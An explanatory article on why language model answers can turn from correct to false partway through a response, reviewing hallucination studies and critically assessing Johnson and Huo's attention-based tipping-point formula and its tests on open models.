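# Why a language model's response can turn from correct to wrong partway through, and whether this can be predicted or explained

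## What a mid-response tip is and how a model writes a response

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, writes its response a small piece at a time. Sometimes the response starts out correct and turns false partway through, with no change of tone. Here is a constructed example, an answer to a request for a short biography of the physicist Lise Meitner:

> Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1878. She studied physics at the University of Vienna and moved to Berlin in 1907, where she worked with the chemist Otto Hahn. In 1951 she published a memoir, *The Quiet Laboratory*, which won the Austrian State Prize for Literature.

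The first two sentences are true, but Meitner never wrote the memoir or won the prize. The invented title appears in the same kind of sentence as the true facts, with the same kind of date. Johnson and Huo (2026) point out in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* that a fluent and correct opening makes such shifts hard to notice, so users may not start checking until the harm is done.

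A *tip* is a shift of this kind: within one response, from correct text to wrong or misleading text. It has three conditions. The response contains a correct stretch, the text after that stretch goes on being wrong, and someone can locate the *onset*, the first token of the wrong part. (A token is the unit of text that a model produces one at a time, a word or part of a word.)

The onset is hard to locate exactly, and annotators can disagree about it. In the Meitner answer, one annotator might mark "In", where the false sentence begins, while another might mark "a memoir", because "In 1951 she published" could still be completed truthfully. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, had a language model label failed responses and mark each onset, and then had people review the labels. The reviewers confirmed 97 to 99 percent of the failure labels, but kept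 the proposed onset in only 74 to 92 percent of the confirmed cases. Those failures were repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, and the onset of a false claim is probably harder to locate.

The wrong continuation matters because a single error is weak evidence of a tip. Suppose a model gets each fact wrong with a fixed chance of one in ten, independently of the others. On average, it states nine correct facts before its first error, which looks like a correct stretch followed by an onset. But the next fact still has a nine in ten chance of being right, so the error rate is steady and the response has not tipped.

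Many errors in real data are short. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked the wrong passages token by token. The median wrong passage was six to eight tokens long, about the length of a phrase. In responses from Llama 2 13B, one of the four models, 980 of the 1,677 wrong passages followed an earlier wrong passage in the same response, with unmarked text in between. So a marked passage in such data may be a slip from which the response recovered.

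In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring the whole pattern. They had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write 500 Wikipedia-style biographies, split each one into single facts, and checked every fact automatically. For each possible split point in a biography, they averaged the share of facts before it that were right and the share after it that were wrong. The highest average is the biography's score, and the split that produces it is the "drift point". In their illustration, 88 percent of the facts before the best split are right and 78 percent of those after it are wrong, for a score of 0.83. The 500 biographies averaged 0.78, and GPT-4 scored about the same.

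That average overstates the pattern a little, because the score takes the best of many splits, so even a random order of right and wrong facts tends to score above 0.5. Spataru and colleagues therefore also shuffled the facts to see how often a random order scored as high. On that test, more than 40 percent of the biographies showed a significant separation. The correct stretch was often short. Fewer than 7 percent of the biographies had ten correct facts before the first wrong one, and in 37 percent the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models.

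The wrong part of a response can be close to the truth. In one example from Spataru and colleagues, a biography of the actor Matthew Perry was correct for several sentences, then wrongly said that he attended the University of Southern California, where he was a member of the Sigma Chi fraternity. They found that Perry had intended to enrol at that university, and that the same phrase about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page.

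### What a tip is easily confused with

The usual word for false content in a model's output is *hallucination*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes from MIT by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), counts any false information that a model outputs, plausible or not. Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. These definitions all concern what the text claims, whereas "tip" refers to where in the response the claims become wrong. Many hallucinations involve no tip.

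For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each answer was wrong from its first word, so none of them turned from correct to wrong partway through. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) uses "tipping" more broadly, including for cases where the bad content comes immediately.

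The same three dates are also an example of samples that disagree. Getting one right answer and one wrong one to the same question does not necessarily mean that the model changed its answer partway through a response, because each response may be consistent from beginning to end. Comparing samples can still help explain a tip, because when two share an opening and then diverge, the point where they diverge shows where the error became possible.

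Errors can also build up over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a final solution too early, and then rely on it.

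*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older or smaller models on longer conversations in which they had to keep track of things like a budget or warehouse stock. With the full conversation in the input, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a separate program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the full conversation. The summary shortened the input, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

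Drift across turns develops over several replies, with new user messages between them, while a tip happens within a single response. Their mechanisms may overlap a good deal, because a model processes its own earlier replies in the same way as the earlier words of the response it is writing.

### From scores to words

At each step a model takes all the text so far, the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its probability is

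$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 1.6. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.95, which gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles both scores before taking exponentials, and the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Lower temperatures widen the gap further. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. So if the lower-scoring token leads to a falsehood, the model will produce that falsehood in 40 percent of runs at temperature 1, in 31 percent at temperature 0.5, and never under greedy decoding. If the token that leads to the falsehood has the higher score, greedy decoding produces the falsehood every time.

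A tip can therefore happen without random sampling. Spataru and colleagues generated their biographies at a temperature of 0.6, so chance played a part, but they report that other decoding methods changed the drift score only slightly.

Greedy decoding should make a response exactly repeatable, but on commercial services it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. On a typical server, the order depends on how many requests it processes together, which no single user controls. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Some services also don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, which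 passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Researchers who need exact reruns are better off running open models on their own machines.

After the model picks a token, that token joins the input for the next step. In ordinary token-by-token writing, the model can add a correction later but cannot delete what it has written. Once the Meitner answer contains "she published a memoir", the most natural continuation is a title, and after that, perhaps a prize. Each step can be a sensible continuation of the text before it, even though the result is false.

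### Attention, layers and the residual stream

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so $(2,1)\cdot(1,3) = 2 + 3 = 5$. It grows when the vectors are longer or point in more similar directions. It is zero for vectors at right angles, such as $(2,1)$ and $(-1,2)$.

*Attention* is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) gives a simplified version in its appendix. Each token so far gets a score, the dot product of its vector with the current token's vector. The exponential formula above turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The model then averages the token vectors using those weights to get the *context vector*. Real models first multiply the vectors by matrices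 of learned numbers, a step the simplified version omits to keep the algebra readable.

Because the attention weights sum to one, adding a token reduces the weights of the existing tokens even if their scores stay the same. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the attention scores 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the context vector is $(0.73, 0.27)$. If a third token identical to the second is added, also with a score of 0, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the context vector moves to $(0.58, 0.42)$.

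The input fully determines this weighting. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* gives the attention formula a temperature separate from the one used to choose tokens, and *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) measures the disorder of the attention weights. Attention can spread thinly over many tokens even under greedy decoding.

A full model repeats the operation in a stack of *layers*, each of which combines attention with a further computation at each token position. The three open models that De Negri and colleagues studied have 32 layers each. The *residual stream* is the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the newest position with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the scores, such as the 2.0 and 1.6 above.

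Researchers can record an open model's residual stream at any layer. They can also overwrite it while the model is writing and see how the text changes.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for tips:

- Good and wrong content compete inside the attention mechanism, and as good content piles up the balance can swing to the wrong side, as Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, argue.
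- Most tokens make little difference, but at a few "forking tokens" a likely alternative would have changed the final answer.
- The model runs out of facts it has learned and keeps writing in the same style, or makes one early error and then builds on it.
- Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, reach the right result and then reconsider it needlessly.

These explanations can overlap. A forking token might occur exactly where the model lacks the knowledge it needs, and a needless reconsideration might start with one unlucky word. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and three kinds of evidence can help distinguish them.

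One method is to resample from a given token, which means keeping the response up to that token, discarding the rest, and letting the model continue many times. If 90 of 100 continuations stayed true when the cut fell just before "published" in the Meitner answer, but only 10 of 100 when it fell just after, that one token would have made most of the difference. A slow decline over several sentences would fit better with the model having run out of knowledge. With a reasoning model, the obvious place to cut is right after the correct result first appears. Johnson and Huo make the stronger claim that the prompt and the training fix the turning point before the model writes its first word. Testing this requires comparing the predicted position with the actual one.

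Resampling locates the turn but doesn't show what inside the model produced it. To investigate the cause, researchers change internal states, for example by copying part of the residual stream from a run that stayed correct into a run that is about to tip. If the response then stays correct, the copied state had some influence on the outcome. A difference between the two runs is weaker evidence on its own, since it could be a by-product of the turn. If competition for attention causes the turn, changing the attention weights should change when it starts or prevent it.

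To tell whether an alarm came before or after the error, researchers need data in which annotators have marked the onset. Such data can also help distinguish between possible causes. If the model is running out of relevant knowledge, its uncertainty might rise over the sentences before the onset. If an early error causes the later ones, the clearest change should come after that first error, when the false token has become part of the input.

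## The attention formula for a tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, explain tips by the arithmetic of attention. On their account, a tip can happen without chance or a faulty fact. A model that has learned a subject perfectly and receives a harmless question could begin with correct content and still turn to wrong content, because every correct item it adds changes the average from which it computes the next one.

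If this is right, tips should turn up in every model that uses attention, whoever built it. Johnson is careful about the scope of the claim. "We're not saying this explains everything about these models," he told the website FirstPrinciples. His argument is that they all share one building block, the attention head. (A head is one unit that carries out the attention operation, and real models run several in parallel in each layer.)

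In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson removed everything except attention from the layers of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. Under greedy decoding, the stripped model still tipped into repeating itself, as the full model did. So attention alone can switch the output from one kind of content to another. But this switch was into repetition, and the experiment doesn't show how often a similar switch turns true text false.

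### How good content can lead to wrong content

The theory treats a response as a string of items, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. Each kind of item has a fixed vector: A for neutral content such as the user's question, G for good content and W for wrong content. At every step, the head averages the vectors of the items so far, weighted according to their dot products with the newest item's vector. It then produces the kind of content whose vector has the largest dot product with this average, called the context vector.

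Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), G = (0.820, 0) and W = (0.866, 0.5). The prompt is a single A, so the context vector starts at A, which is nearer to G: A·G is 0.314 and A·W only 0.171. The head produces G. That G is now the newest item, and it has a larger dot product with itself (0.672) than with A (0.314), so it takes 59 percent of the attention. The following steps continue in the same way:

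| Items so far | Attention on A | Score of G | Score of W | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.171 | G |
| A G | 0.41 | 0.525 | 0.488 | G |
| A G G | 0.26 | 0.580 | 0.571 | G |
| A G G G | 0.19 | 0.605 | 0.608 | W |

Each new G moves the context vector closer to G, which raises both scores, but W's rises faster. If the context vector reached G exactly, G would score G·G = 0.672 and W would score G·W = 0.710, so W must overtake G before that point. With these vectors, G stays ahead only until the prompt's share of the attention drops below 0.21.

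The first version of the theory, the April 2025 paper by Johnson and Huo, describes this as attention spreading so thin that it suddenly "snaps". Thinning alone isn't enough, because if G·G were larger than G·W, G would stay ahead however little attention remained on the prompt. The change inside the head is also more gradual than the change in the text. A reader sees three equally good items and then a bad one, while G's lead over W shrinks from 0.143 to 0.037 to 0.009 before it disappears.

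### Deriving the formula

Suppose the head has already produced $n$ good items. The newest item is G, so each prompt item $P$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{P\cdot G/T}$ and each G gets a weight proportional to $e^{G\cdot G/T}$. Here $T$ is attention's own temperature, not the one that controls chance. The context vector is

$$c = \frac{\sum_P e^{P\cdot G/T}\,P \;+\; n\,e^{G\cdot G/T}\,G}{Z}$$

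where $Z$ is the sum of all the weights. W overtakes G when $c\cdot W > c\cdot G$. Since $Z$ is positive and appears on both sides, it drops out, and collecting the prompt terms on the right gives

$$n\,(G\cdot W - G\cdot G)\,e^{G\cdot G/T} \;>\; \sum_P (P\cdot G - P\cdot W)\,e^{P\cdot G/T}.$$

The right side is the advantage that the prompt gives to G. The left side is the advantage that the good items themselves give to W, and it grows by the same amount with each one. If G·W is larger than G·G, dividing by the bracket on the left gives the formula in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, from February 2026:

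$$n^* = \frac{\sum_P (P\cdot G - P\cdot W)\,e^{P\cdot G/T}}{(G\cdot W - G\cdot G)\,e^{G\cdot G/T}}$$

The *tipping number* n* is how many good items come before the first wrong one. It is the formula's result rounded up to the next whole number, because the head can't produce part of an item. With $T = 1$, the vectors in the table give 2.65, so n* is 3.

In their April 2025 formula, Johnson and Huo left any G's in the prompt out of the sum and subtracted their number at the end. The newer form gives the same answer without the extra step, because each G in the sum contributes exactly −1. In a head that is going to tip, each piece of good content in the prompt therefore brings the tip one item closer, as if it had already been generated.

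### Wrong at once, wrong later or never wrong

For a prompt with a single item A, two comparisons settle what happens. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, set out three cases:

| Which does A favour? | Which do the G's favour? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| W (A·W > A·G) | either | wrong at once, n* = 0 |
| G (A·G > A·W) | W (G·W > G·G) | good, then wrong after n* items |
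| G (A·G > A·W) | G (G·G > G·W) | never wrong, n* infinite |

Anyone who uses the formula has to look at the numerator and denominator separately, because the ratio is negative when the output never goes wrong and can also be negative when the output is wrong from the start. Only an output that starts correct and goes wrong later has a tipping point, and a reader won't see it if the response ends before n* items.

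For the wrong content to continue after the tip, the papers also require W·W to be larger than G·W. In the bare one-head model, this condition is automatic. The squared distance between G and W can't be negative, so G·G + W·W is at least 2G·W. If G·W exceeds G·G, then W·W must exceed G·W. Attention also shifts toward W once W is the newest item, so the head never switches back from W to G.

That strong prediction is hard to reconcile with data in which many errors last only a phrase before the text recovers. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* allows for recovery by adding the other parts of a layer, which make the dynamics nonlinear. The output can then alternate, as in GGWWGGWW, but the formula for n* covers only the first switch.

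### What changing the prompt does

The February 2026 paper illustrates the effect of a prompt with $T = 1$, G = (0.8, 0), W = (0.9, 0.5) and A = (0.4, −0.3). The prompt is ACCA, which stands for neutral content A, two items of added content C, and A again.

The denominator and each A's contribution to the numerator don't depend on C. G·W − G·G is 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08, so the denominator is $0.08\,e^{0.64} = 0.152$. Each A favours G by 0.32 − 0.21 = 0.11 and contributes $0.11\,e^{0.32} = 0.151$ to the numerator. Each A therefore adds almost exactly one good item to n*, and the prompt AA without C would give n* = 2.

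Now let C = (0.2, 0.2). Its dot product is 0.16 with G and 0.28 with W, so it favours W by 0.12:

$$\frac{2(0.11)e^{0.32} - 2(0.12)e^{0.16}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} = \frac{0.303 - 0.282}{0.152} \approx 0.14$$

The tipping number is 1, which means one good item and then a wrong one. If C points the opposite way, at (−0.2, −0.2), it favours G by 0.12:

$$\frac{2(0.11)e^{0.32} + 2(0.12)e^{-0.16}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} = \frac{0.303 + 0.205}{0.152} \approx 3.34$$

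Now n* is 4. The user has asked the same thing in both cases, and only the added content differs.

The C that leans towards W reduces the number of good items by about 1.9, while its mirror image increases it by only about 1.3. The difference comes from the exponentials. The harmful C also resembles G somewhat, so it receives more attention once the head has started to produce G.

Content at right angles to both G and W has no effect on n*, which is why Johnson and Huo claim that polite words make no difference. Their multispin paper uses the prompt ACCA, where C is at right angles to both. The two C's have no effect, but the second A doubles the ratio from 2.65 to 5.29, so n* rises from 3 to 6.

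The count of four in the February example covers only the competition between G and W. If the head can also produce A, then with C = (−0.2, −0.2) it produces A twice before its first G, and those two A's raise the number of G's to six. In a similar case, ACCA, the output goes from A to G and then from G to W, and the multispin paper applies the formula to each switch in turn. For a real vocabulary, then, the formula gives the right count only if the user knows which two contents are competing.

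The prompt appears only in the numerator, so a better prompt can delay the tip, perhaps beyond the end of the response, but can't eliminate it. Whether a tip would ever happen depends on G·W and G·G, which come from training. In a real model, the effects of the prompt and training are harder to separate because the internal vector for a sentence depends on the text before it. Adding C could also change the vectors for G and W, which the formula treats as fixed.

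### Why W has to be longer than G

The delayed tip depends on G·W being larger than G·G, which sounds paradoxical. How can good content match wrong content better than it matches itself? It can because the dot product depends on length as well as direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, then

$$G\cdot W = |G|\,|W|\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G\cdot W > G\cdot G \;\text{ requires }\; |W|\cos\theta > |G|.$$

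G·W can exceed G·G only if W is longer than G, because the cosine of the angle between them is never above 1. The larger the angle, the longer W must be. In the February example, G has length 0.8, W has length 1.03, and the angle between them is 29 degrees. Shrinking W to 0.8 without turning it reduces G·W from 0.72 to 0.56, which is below G·G. With A as the prompt, the head would then produce good content forever.

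(A prompt with several items allows one exception. When the newest item changes from a prompt item to G, the attention weights on the prompt change too, and this can put W ahead after the first G. But at equal lengths further G's would work against W, so this isn't the mechanism that the theory describes.)

I think the most serious gap in the bare model is that nothing in the theory explains why wrong content should have longer vectors than good content.

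The papers include vector length in their calculations. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* uses raw dot products because attention operates on them, and reports cosine similarity, which ignores length, only as a check on close cases. With cosine similarity, a delayed tip would be impossible, since G's similarity to itself is already the maximum of 1. However, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* notes that GPT-2 rescales its vectors to a standard length before each layer's attention uses them, so the raw lengths are not quite the ones its attention uses.

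Learned matrices offer a way around the objection. Huo and Johnson (2025) write out the full calculation for a head in *Capturing AI's Attention*. The head transforms the newest item with a query matrix and every item with a key matrix, then takes the dot products of the results. These two matrices therefore determine how much attention each item gets. A value matrix then transforms what each item contributes to the scores of the possible next items.

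The value matrix can reverse the comparison between G·W and G·G. Suppose G = (1, 0) and W = (0, 1), which have equal length. G·W is 0 and G·G is 1, so in the bare model good content only strengthens itself. If the value matrix turns every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, G becomes (0, 1), whose dot product is 1 with W and 0 with G. Each good item now raises the score of wrong content, even though G and W are equally long. The query and key matrices can't do this alone, because they change the weights in the average, and therefore the timing, but not the vector that each G contributes.

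In the multispin paper, Johnson and Huo suggest that their vectors can represent the output of the query and key matrices. This works only in special cases, because their model uses the same vectors as queries, keys, values and candidates for the next item, whereas a trained head transforms them differently for each role. If the matrices make delayed tips possible, a test of the inequality should include them.

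Johnson and Huo simulated a complete layer with ten heads and its own query, key and value matrices. In 40 of 50 runs with different random numbers, the first wrong item came at step 5, compared with step 4 for attention alone, and every run tipped within 12 steps. But they built the matrices from simple selections of coordinates plus a little noise, and started from vectors that already tip. The result shows that small disturbances barely shift the tipping point, but it doesn't show how trained matrices behave.

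Information about word order may also cause tipping. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson simulate a head with a four-word vocabulary that includes GOOD = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and EVIL = (0.4, 0.15, 0.4). The dot product of GOOD with itself (G·G) is 0.26 and with EVIL (G·W) is 0.245, so a build-up of GOOD shouldn't favour EVIL. But when they mixed in each word's position at a weight of 10 percent, the head still produced GOOD first and later switched to EVIL. The inequality is therefore a condition for tipping in the bare model, but more realistic heads can tip without it.

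### From one head to many layers

The April 2025 formula describes a single attention head whose query and key matrices leave vectors unchanged. Johnson and Huo checked it on an example with n* = 10, and it exactly matched a step-by-step simulation of the head. They acknowledge that the two had to match. The result confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about trained models.

In August 2025 the multispin paper treated the attention head as a problem in thermal physics, where each item is a spin and a larger dot product means a lower energy. This extended the account to responses that tip more than once, and added a first, rough argument about layers. When Johnson and Huo followed their example vectors through ten simulated layers, A, G and W moved closer together while C moved away. They inferred that good and wrong content might end up close together in the last layer of a large model even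 if they start far apart. They also suggested that very large models might amplify tips, but supported this only with theory and simulation.

The February 2026 version connected the formula to models that people use. Its "effective head" stands in for all the heads and layers together, and G and W become the centres of *basins*, regions of internal states from which a model tends to keep producing one kind of content. Johnson and Huo found each centre by averaging the internal states a model produced for six example phrases. They took these states from the second-to-last layer because the formula replaces the last one. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, so what the formula captures must form after that layer.

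In their *PNAS Nexus* paper, Johnson and Huo found that the gap between the competing dot products in open models grew by a factor of up to 617 between the first layer and the second-to-last. They also report that successive layers bring the competing basins into a shared subspace, as the one-head formula assumes. Dot products grow with vector length, so some of the increase may reflect longer vectors rather than a clearer preference for one basin. Johnson and Huo treat their model as a simplification, comparing it to a paper plane, which can't capture the details of modern aviation.

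By July 2026 they had derived a version for any number of layers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* treats the single effective head as a limiting case and refers to its "massive over-simplifications". The new version includes the residual stream. After many layers, the vector at the newest position is still a mixture of A and G, and W takes over when the share of A falls below

$$\frac{G\cdot(W-G)}{(A-G)\cdot(G-W)}.$$

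For the vectors in the first table, the threshold is 0.21, the same as for one head. Each additional layer mixes some of the prompt back into every position, so in deeper stacks the prompt's share falls towards the threshold more slowly and the response tips later.

How much later the tipping point comes depends on how the attention weights are spread. If they concentrate on a few items in the deeper layers, the delay levels off. In simulations of up to 20 layers, about five layers were enough to determine the timing. If the weights stay evenly spread, the delay grows without limit as layers are added. With the same A, G and W, one model could therefore tip early and another only after any realistic response would have ended.

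The July paper's general equation allows several heads and learned value matrices. To derive the explicit threshold, however, Huo and Johnson again use one head per layer, leave out word order and assume the matrices leave vectors unchanged. The prompt's share can cross the threshold only if the threshold lies between 0 and 1. When A favours G, this requires G·W to exceed G·G, so the equal-length objection applies to the many-layer formula too.

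## How well the attention formula predicts real models

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven open models, using three questions that invite a wrong answer. The formula usually predicted correctly whether a model would go wrong at once or later. But most of the answers were wrong from the start, so these tests provide little evidence about answers that turn wrong partway through, which the formula was meant to explain.

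### How the test works

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo used six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). The models were GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT-125m and OPT-350m from Meta. Johnson and Huo chose small models because these can run offline on ordinary phones, where no outside filter checks the output. None of the six has had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

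Each of the six models received three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" This gives 18 cases. The control question, "What is the capital of France?", doesn't count towards the score.

For the flat-Earth question, G is the average of six phrases like "The Earth is round" and W the average of six like "The Earth is flat". The prediction then takes four steps:

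1. The model adds one token to the question under greedy decoding.
2. The internal states of the question and that token, averaged, give the vector A.
3. If A·W is at least as large as A·G, the prediction is "wrong at once", or n* = 0.
4. Otherwise, the formula gives n*, rounded up to a whole number.

In April 2025, Johnson and Huo claimed that the tipping point is fixed before the model writes anything. The one-token step is compatible with this claim because, under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the first token. But the model still has to begin its answer before anyone can apply the formula this way.

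A bigger problem is how the test determined what each model actually did. It let the model write up to 300 tokens and checked for the first one on the wrong side. According to *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, this check also used the model's internal states. The prediction and the outcome are therefore both comparisons with the same G and W. If W captured something other than falsehood, such as the topic of flatness, both could shift together and the formula would still score well.

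Johnson and Huo checked the vector-based detection of wrong content by separately classifying the generated sentences by their meaning, without using vectors. The two methods agreed in 16 of the 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is true, but it shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", and its vectors place it with the wrong content. This is a weakness for a warning system, because a good answer to a loaded question often has to repeat the false claim to deny it.

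### What 16 out of 18 is worth

On the main question, whether wrong content would come immediately or later, the formula was also right in 16 of 18 cases. The sentence check had the same score by coincidence. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13 cases. The formula made only two mistakes, so it got at least three of the other five right. Those five cases are nearly all the evidence from the six models about delay.

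In May 2026, Johnson and Huo added Pythia-12B, which is about 30 times larger than the largest of the original six models. The score rose to 19 correct predictions out of 21, so all three new ones were apparently correct. The July paper reports the same score for the same seven models and three questions, so it isn't a further test.

Johnson and Huo report that a score of 19 out of 21 would occur by chance about once in 9,000 tries, assuming each guess is a coin toss. A fairer comparison is with someone who knows that most of these answers go wrong immediately. If each guess had a 13 in 18 chance of being right, that person would score at least 16 out of 18 about 9 percent of the time, and at least 19 out of 21 about 4 percent of the time.

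Even these figures are too favourable, because they treat the cases as independent. The same three questions recur throughout, and each developer's models share training data. In all six small models, the question's own vector favoured W for both the flat-Earth and the vaccine prompts. Johnson and Huo calculate that, for each prompt, the six models would agree by chance 3 percent of the time, though they acknowledge that related models are not fully independent. If only the three developers count as independent, all three would agree by chance one time in four. Since those two prompts tend towards immediate failure, most of the delayed cases may come from the single question about hurting people.

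Johnson and Huo also tested how much the difference between A·W and A·G depends on the choice of phrases, by repeatedly redrawing the six phrases at random with repeats allowed. For most combinations of model and prompt, the resulting range included zero, so a different draw could have reversed the comparison. They attribute this to having only six phrases and put more weight on the agreement between models. They also found that A favoured W in a second program with different phrases.

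Which side wins may depend largely on whether G or W is the longer vector. Johnson and Huo find that the difference in raw dot products, once scaled, is usually 10 to 100 times larger than the difference in cosine similarity, which ignores length. But the length of an averaged vector can depend on things unrelated to truth. In many language models, the vector at the first position is far longer than the others, so a shorter phrase can produce a longer average. In Pythia-12B, the six wrong flat-Earth phrases total 29 tokens and the six good ones total 31. It isn't clear whether this small difference matters, but using phrases of equal length would remove the doubt.

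The abstract of Johnson and Huo's *PNAS Nexus* article gives a success rate of 94 percent for "non-ambiguous cases". This matches the February result of 15 out of 16, which excludes two cases where G and W were nearly tied. Excluding such cases is reasonable if the formula can identify them in advance, and Johnson and Huo propose treating a prediction as unreliable when A·W and A·G are nearly equal. But the 94 percent doesn't cover those cases, in which a user still needs an answer.

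Johnson and Huo ran all of these tests themselves. Their July paper cites a GPT-2 study by Bhattacharjee and Lee as independent physics work that adopts their one-head model. A replication would need new questions, preferably ones where most answers start out correct.

### Does it predict the number?

George Washington University's *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025) introduced the formula to journalists as a way to "pinpoint the moment" when a model's output turns. For real models, the scores above measure only whether the formula correctly predicts if wrong content comes immediately or later. A prediction of n* = 2 would count as a success for an answer that went wrong after 20 good items, because the predicted and actual turns both come later.

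*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* compares predicted and observed values of n*, and treats a difference of one as within the expected accuracy. It reports that the two sets of results overlap, within their 95 percent confidence intervals, in every range of n*. But with only 18 cases, these intervals are so wide that it's hard for them not to overlap. For example, if two of the 18 cases fall into a range, the interval for that share runs from about 1 to 35 percent.

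The paper also describes its calculation of n* inconsistently. It states that all results use raw dot products, but elsewhere that n* is calculated from vectors scaled to equal length, which would rule out any delayed tip.

It is also unclear what n* counts. In May, Johnson and Huo describe it as the number of sentences or phrases before the turn, but the observed value in the main test is in tokens. Three good sentences before the turn are a much longer stretch of text than three good tokens.

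The close numerical agreement comes from toy examples. In one, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* calculates 3.08 good items before the first wrong one and observes three. Rounding 3.08 up would give four, and the paper mentions that versions of the formula use different counting conventions. Such an example checks the mathematics of a simplified system in which the vectors for G and W are known exactly, but it doesn't show that averages of six phrases can locate an onset in a trained model.

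In a proper test, people would read many responses that begin correctly, such as short biographies, and mark where each one goes wrong. The formula would then have to predict those positions better than simple guesses, such as the average position in other responses.

### What happens inside the models

Johnson and Huo also tracked the competition through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. At each layer they took the average vector of the question, C, and calculated C·W − C·G. A positive value means that wrong content has the advantage.

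For the flat-Earth question, the difference was close to zero at the input and slightly negative in the first few layers. Johnson and Huo say the model would have given the good answer if it had been forced to answer there. From the third layer on, the difference grew steadily towards W, reaching 405 times its early size. Across the three loaded questions, it grew to between 327 and 405 times its early size, compared with only 25 times for the question about the capital of France.

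The way the vectors clustered also changed from layer to layer. At the input, the largest cluster contained 12 of the 65 tracked tokens. After one layer it contained 63. The tokens then separated, came together again in a single cluster from layer 17 to layer 28, and finally split into good and wrong groups. Most of the separation between G and W developed inside that single cluster. So the model's layers build up its internal preference for the wrong answer, which isn't already present in the vectors for the words of the question.

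The comparison with the control is useful because vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer regardless of the question. But 405 is a ratio to a starting value near zero, so a small change in that value changes the ratio a lot. With half the starting value, the same final value would have given a ratio of 810. The absolute difference at the last layers would be easier to interpret.

In the Pythia-12B analysis, the switch from good to wrong happens between layers, before the model has written its first word. According to the formula, a positive difference at the end means that the answer is wrong from the start. The analysis may help explain why a model gives a false answer to a loaded question, but no part of the answer it follows is correct, so it doesn't show a response turning from correct to wrong partway through.

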